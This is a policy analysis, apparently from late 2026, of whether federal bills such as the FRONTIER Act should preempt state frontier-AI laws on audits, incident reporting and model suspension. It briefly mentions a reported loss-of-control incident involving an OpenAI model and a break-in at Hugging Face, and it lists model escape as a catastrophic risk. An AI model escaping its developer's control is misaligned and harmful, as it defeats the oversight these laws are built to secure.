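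The rewrite looks like a victory for the administration, but the lawsuits were not the only reason for it. Polis had expressed doubts about the law when he signed it, and legislators had already postponed it in 2025. The rewrite also left other states without a court ruling on whether the federal arguments are valid.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then tried a different theory, based on the federal ban on deception. The executive order had asked it to explain when a state law that requires changes to a model's truthful outputs conflicts with that ban. On July 1, 2026, seven weeks after Colorado replaced its law, the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement. According to the proposal, a law like the one Colorado replaced is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

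A policy statement is only an agency's view of the law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's declaration that its drug labelling rules preempted state injury lawsuits. The FTC's theory would also have little effect on SB 53, which requires developers to publish plans and reports but not to alter a model's output.

Political pressure worked faster in Utah, where Republican state representative Doug Fiefia had introduced HB 286. The bill resembled SB 53 but also required child protection plans for popular chatbots. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it cleared a state House committee without dissent. On February 12, the White House told the state Senate's majority leader in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The letter had no legal force, but the bill died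 in the Senate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia had withdrawn it.

Republican voters don't appear to have held the bill against Fiefia. In June, he beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote. Many other issues can affect a single primary, so the result is weak evidence about AI, but it suggests that a Republican can defy the White House on the subject and still win.

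The pressure mostly failed in other states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in the same month as Trump's order, and Illinois and Connecticut enacted their frontier laws in 2026. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto the bill, but he signed it.

### The federal bills

A statute would avoid the weaknesses of the executive order. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that paired safety duties with preemption. They followed it in July with a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been privately showing lawmakers its own draft.

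The table compares the three proposals. The June draft's terms come mainly from Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and the Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The July bill's terms come from the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describe Anthropic's draft.

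| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heavier duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years; more duties above $5 billion and $10 billion | Probably developers earning over $500 million a year from AI or spending over $1 billion a year on AI research |
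| Outside checks | Third-party audits | Annual audit; for the largest developers, continuing assessment by a licensed IVO, with a report at least every six months | Periodic evaluation by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
| Incident reports | To federal and state regulators | To the Commerce Department within 72 hours; to law enforcement within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | To the Commerce Department |
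| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | Yes |
| Who can halt a model | A court, if the developer breaks the rules | The commerce secretary, in an emergency | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| State laws displaced | Those "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, for three years | Those imposing duties on developers about risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting, with no end date | Some laws on the same three subjects |

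The June draft's preemption clause was broad because "development" could cover so much. Trahan's office expected it to displace a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks. The office wrote that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the draft made no legal distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it. Lawyers at DLA Piper concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could preempt all three states' frontier laws.

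States could still have regulated how people use AI, but development and use are hard to separate. If a state banned chatbots that encourage teenagers to harm themselves, a developer that could comply only by retraining its model might argue that the state was regulating development. In a June letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize" the clause in court.

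### What section 9(b) would leave standing

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is more specific. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosing information about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) identifies SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets.

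California might argue that SB 53's obligations are not "new", because the state enacted them first. A developer would answer that the clause also stops states from enforcing laws, which makes little sense if it applies only to future laws, and would point to the sponsors' summary. The developer would probably win, but Congress could avoid the dispute by deleting "new".

For California, the clause would probably have these effects:

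- SB 53's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports would go.
- Its whistleblower protection would probably stay, since employment retaliation isn't one of the three areas.
- SB 813 and AB 1405 would have a good chance of surviving, because they mostly regulate auditors rather than developers.
- Attorney General Rob Bonta's suit against OpenAI could continue. The bill preserves general laws that don't target AI developers, and he is relying on unfair competition and public nuisance law.
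- The November proposals for mandatory audits and 48-hour reports would be off the table.
- The proposed shutdown power is harder to call. It falls outside the three areas, but a developer could argue that it conflicts with the federal emergency procedure.

The bill could also leave a gap between state and federal rules. It gives developers a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks and hire auditors, but section 9 has no delayed start. If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, SB 53's framework rules could lapse that day, while the federal ones might not apply until July 1, 2028. Incident reporting could lapse for up to 180 days while the Commerce Department sets up its system.

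Despite this, the FRONTIER Act is stronger than SB 53 in several ways. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. The federal bill has no such condition, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. The 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If OpenAI reached that point on July 20, its report would have been due by July 23. Fines could reach $1 million per day for each violation. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which would make it harder for developers to get away with vague promises.

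The standard for the largest developers is odder, because an IVO would have to assess whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that might speed up cancer research could pass with a risk that would disqualify a less useful one. This is a defensible way to think about policy, but an auditor would have to estimate the value of future medical advances to apply it.

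The FRONTIER Act also drops the June draft's whistleblower protections. Any member of the public, including an employee, could still confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department, so Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* slightly overstates the problem when it objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue to report violations. The gap, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, is that nothing in the bill would stop a company from firing an employee who made such a report.

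State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and could sue developers under the federal law. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to pause while the federal one continued. An administration friendly to a developer could therefore delay a strong state case by bringing a weak federal one.

### Emergency orders and judges

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days. The developer could get a hearing before the department, which would have to show adequate evidence. But courts normally could not review the order until the secretary made it final. A 45-day suspension of a product worth $50 million a week would cost the developer about $320 million. A final order would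 last 90 days, and the secretary would need a new finding to renew it.

These rules would still improve on Washington's suspension of two Anthropic models in June, because the secretary would have to give written reasons and publish final orders. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. An administration might get around that by citing another reason, such as ordinary national security.

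Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before suspending a model, and it would bar every other agency from suspending one. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic has an interest in these limits, having lost its own models for nearly three weeks, but requiring a judge's approval is also a sensible protection against a vindictive official. However, waiting for a judge could delay an urgent suspension. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so a judge who took four days to decide would have ruled after it ended, even if the government had asked on the first morning.

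Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic had written in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Its draft would override some state laws, so the disagreement is about how strong a federal law must be to justify that.

### Quarterly audits under a ceiling and a floor

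On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would make the federal law a minimum standard for states instead of a maximum. It would preempt only state laws that are less protective than the federal one. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the revision would also expand incident reporting and add audit and disclosure rules for recursive self-improvement. Trahan said in a news release carried by Targeted News Service that the full text would come later.

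Suppose a state requires developers to have an outside audit every quarter and to report incidents within 15 days, while federal law requires an annual audit and incident reports within 72 hours.

| | State law | Federal law | What applies under a ceiling | What applies under a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Four a year | One a year | One a year | Four a year |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |

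The federal ceiling would cut the state's audits from four a year to one. If safety problems begin at random times, the average wait until the next audit would rise from about six weeks to six months. Under a federal floor, the state would keep its quarterly audits, and the faster reporting deadline would replace the slower one.

Without a preemption clause, the developer would have to obey both laws, which it could do. A report on the third day would meet both deadlines, and one of the four state audits might also count as the federal audit. Butler prefers something close to this, telling a panel on December 1 that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave real contradictions to ordinary conflict preemption, as Keith reported.

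It can be hard to tell which rule is stricter. If the state's quarterly audits each take a week and cover only documents, they aren't obviously more protective than a single federal audit in which the auditor spends three months inside the company's systems. The state's 15-day reporting rule is slower than the federal one, but it might cover break-ins that the federal definition leaves out. Displacing it would then leave no deadline for reporting those break-ins. The state could also stop receiving reports, since the federal ones go to the Commerce Department.

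Congress would therefore have to specify whether to compare whole laws or individual rules, and who makes the comparison. If it didn't, judges would decide. A state would sue a developer for missing an audit, the developer would claim that federal law had displaced the requirement, and courts might take years to rule and reach different answers.

It would help if the federal statute defined which state laws survive preemption. Federal medical privacy rules keep state laws that are "more stringent" and define that term to include laws that give patients greater access to their own records. Congress could instead let an agency decide, which would be quicker, but the decisions would depend on who runs the agency. For example, California needs a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency to set stricter rules for car emissions. The agency withdrew one in 2019 and restored it in 2022, after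 a change of president. If the Commerce Department made these decisions about AI, a state's audit law could likewise be blocked under one president and restored under the next.

### How state wording reaches Congress

Many of the federal rules began as state ones. Trahan's office described the June draft as turning leading state laws into nationwide standards, and Baker Botts notes that Anthropic's draft uses language from California's recent laws. The FRONTIER Act follows state texts closely, sometimes almost word for word.

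| Subject | State text | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a catastrophe | SB 53: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | The same |
| Risks from internal use | SB 53: a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | The same, but the Commerce Department must agree to another schedule |
| Contents of an audit report | Illinois SB 315: substantial compliance, material departures and internal controls | Nearly the same list |
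| Deadline for incident reports | New York and Illinois: 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside assessors | California SB 813: IVOs, with no duty to hire one | Licensed IVOs, which the largest developers must hire |
| Theft of model weights | SB 53, summer 2025 version: always reportable | Always reportable |

As the row on stolen weights shows, the FRONTIER Act has SB 53's rule as it stood before California's legislators narrowed it by deleting text. The Act's drafters may have reached the same idea independently, but they clearly knew SB 53 well, since the two texts define a foundation model in almost identical terms.

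SB 813 originally protected developers of certified models from lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act would instead protect the IVOs, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This immunity might persuade small nonprofits to take on work that could otherwise bankrupt them, but it would remove one of the few penalties for a careless assessment.

The work of nonprofits that draft state bills can therefore matter even if Congress displaces the resulting laws. A ceiling would also have a drawback here, because if Congress had barred states in 2024 from writing audit rules, the drafters of the FRONTIER Act would have had no Illinois law to copy in 2026.

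### What a patchwork costs

The main argument for a ceiling is that companies can't sensibly follow 50 different sets of state rules. Trevor Wagener, chief economist at the tech trade group CCIA, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

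That saving is surprising, because most of these laws don't bind federal agencies. About $561 billion of it, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity, and CCIA chose its own assumptions about both. Halving the effect on tax revenue would reduce the total to about $320 billion, and removing it would leave $39 billion.

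The estimate is also of little use for judging frontier laws. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, on subjects from deepfakes to hiring. Only four states have frontier laws, and these apply to a handful of very rich companies. Requiring a developer to send California an incident report is very unlikely to make a business delay buying that developer's AI accounting tool.

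Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, gave better examples on the December 1 panel. Some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they would need to do it. Such rules can put a company in an impossible position, and small businesses may respond by leaving a state.

Frontier developers don't face contradictions like that yet, but their costs could still multiply. Suppose an audit costs $2 million and a state requires four a year. A company that earns $500 million would spend $8 million, or 1.6% of its revenue. If ten states each required four separate audits, it would spend $80 million, or 16%. If all ten accepted the same four, the total would return to $8 million, so states could remove much of the problem by accepting one another's audits, without a federal ceiling.

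A more principled argument for federal rules is that California's legislators answer only to Californians, but their rules affect everyone who uses the models. A catastrophe also wouldn't be confined to one state. Even Fiefia, who plans to reintroduce a frontier bill in Utah, told the panel that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep control of matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

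### Experiment and speed

Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy", which can try different approaches and give Congress examples. Illinois, unlike California, already requires audits. But the analogy is weaker for frontier AI because the same few companies come under every state's law at once, whereas a normal experiment gives different subjects different treatments. Each company will probably adopt one set of practices that satisfies the strictest state, so researchers will struggle to tell which law caused which effect. States are therefore more useful for showing that a rule is workable than for measuring how much it improves safety.

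The states' speed is a better argument against federal preemption. SB 53 took less than nine months from introduction to signature, and California published its proposed changes four months after the Hugging Face break-in. Congress still hasn't passed any frontier AI law.

Fiefia opposes the three-year preemption period, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI." That limit comes from the earlier draft, although Keith connects Fiefia's criticism with the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act as introduced sets no time limit on preemption, which is worse for the states, but it covers fewer subjects.

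Under a federal ceiling, the Commerce Department would have to review its minimum requirements for frameworks every year and could tighten them. But it could raise, not lower, the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that bring a company under the law. If a cheap new training method let a much smaller developer build a dangerous model, neither the department nor the states could extend the disclosure and audit rules to that developer until Congress acted.

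Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, called preemption in the June draft a "generational mistake". That description may be too harsh for preemption in a bill as strong as the FRONTIER Act. If Congress passed it and the Commerce Department enforced it well, most developers would face tougher rules than they do now. But a federal ceiling would keep states from stepping in if the department enforced it badly, and the current administration has preferred voluntary agreements. A federal floor would keep nearly all the benefits while letting states act if the federal government doesn't. Its main drawback is the duplication that companies complain about, which looks manageable so far for frontier laws.

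### After the November elections

Republicans have one last chance to pass a bill before they lose control of Congress on January 3, 2027. Obernolte still hopes the House will approve his summer AI bill by then, according to the Russian newspaper *Vedomosti* (2026). It reported that the bill would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year, which fits the June draft better than the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act between its referral to committees on July 23 and early September. Not all Republicans want preemption. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter" in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

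Any bill that hasn't passed by January 3 expires, and its supporters have to introduce it again. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Trahan may go ahead with her floor without Obernolte, who had not signed on to her changes. The House could pass it with Democratic votes alone. In the Senate, overcoming a filibuster usually takes 60 votes, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans.

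The president is a bigger obstacle. In March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and a floor that keeps every stricter state law wouldn't meet that request. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him. Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A compromise is possible, with stricter federal rules in return for barring stricter state laws on a few subjects, but the FRONTIER Act offered roughly that before Trahan changed it, and Democrats now have less reason to accept it.

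Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies bipartisan openings but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. On the December 1 panel, neither Butler nor Fiefia expected Congress to pass a comprehensive law within a year. Schruers expected some federal movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

Democrats also gained six governorships in the elections, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. They won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. These states may not all regulate frontier AI, since many of the winning candidates talked about data centres and surveillance instead. Republican officials had been investigating OpenAI too. Iowa's outgoing attorney general led the group that sent the August letter telling the company to preserve its records, and her successor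 will have to decide whether to continue.

California's legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah's next session. They will have to draft without knowing whether Congress will eventually bar states from setting stricter rules than federal law. A cautious drafter could put audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections in separate sections, with a clause keeping the rest in force if federal law preempts one of them.
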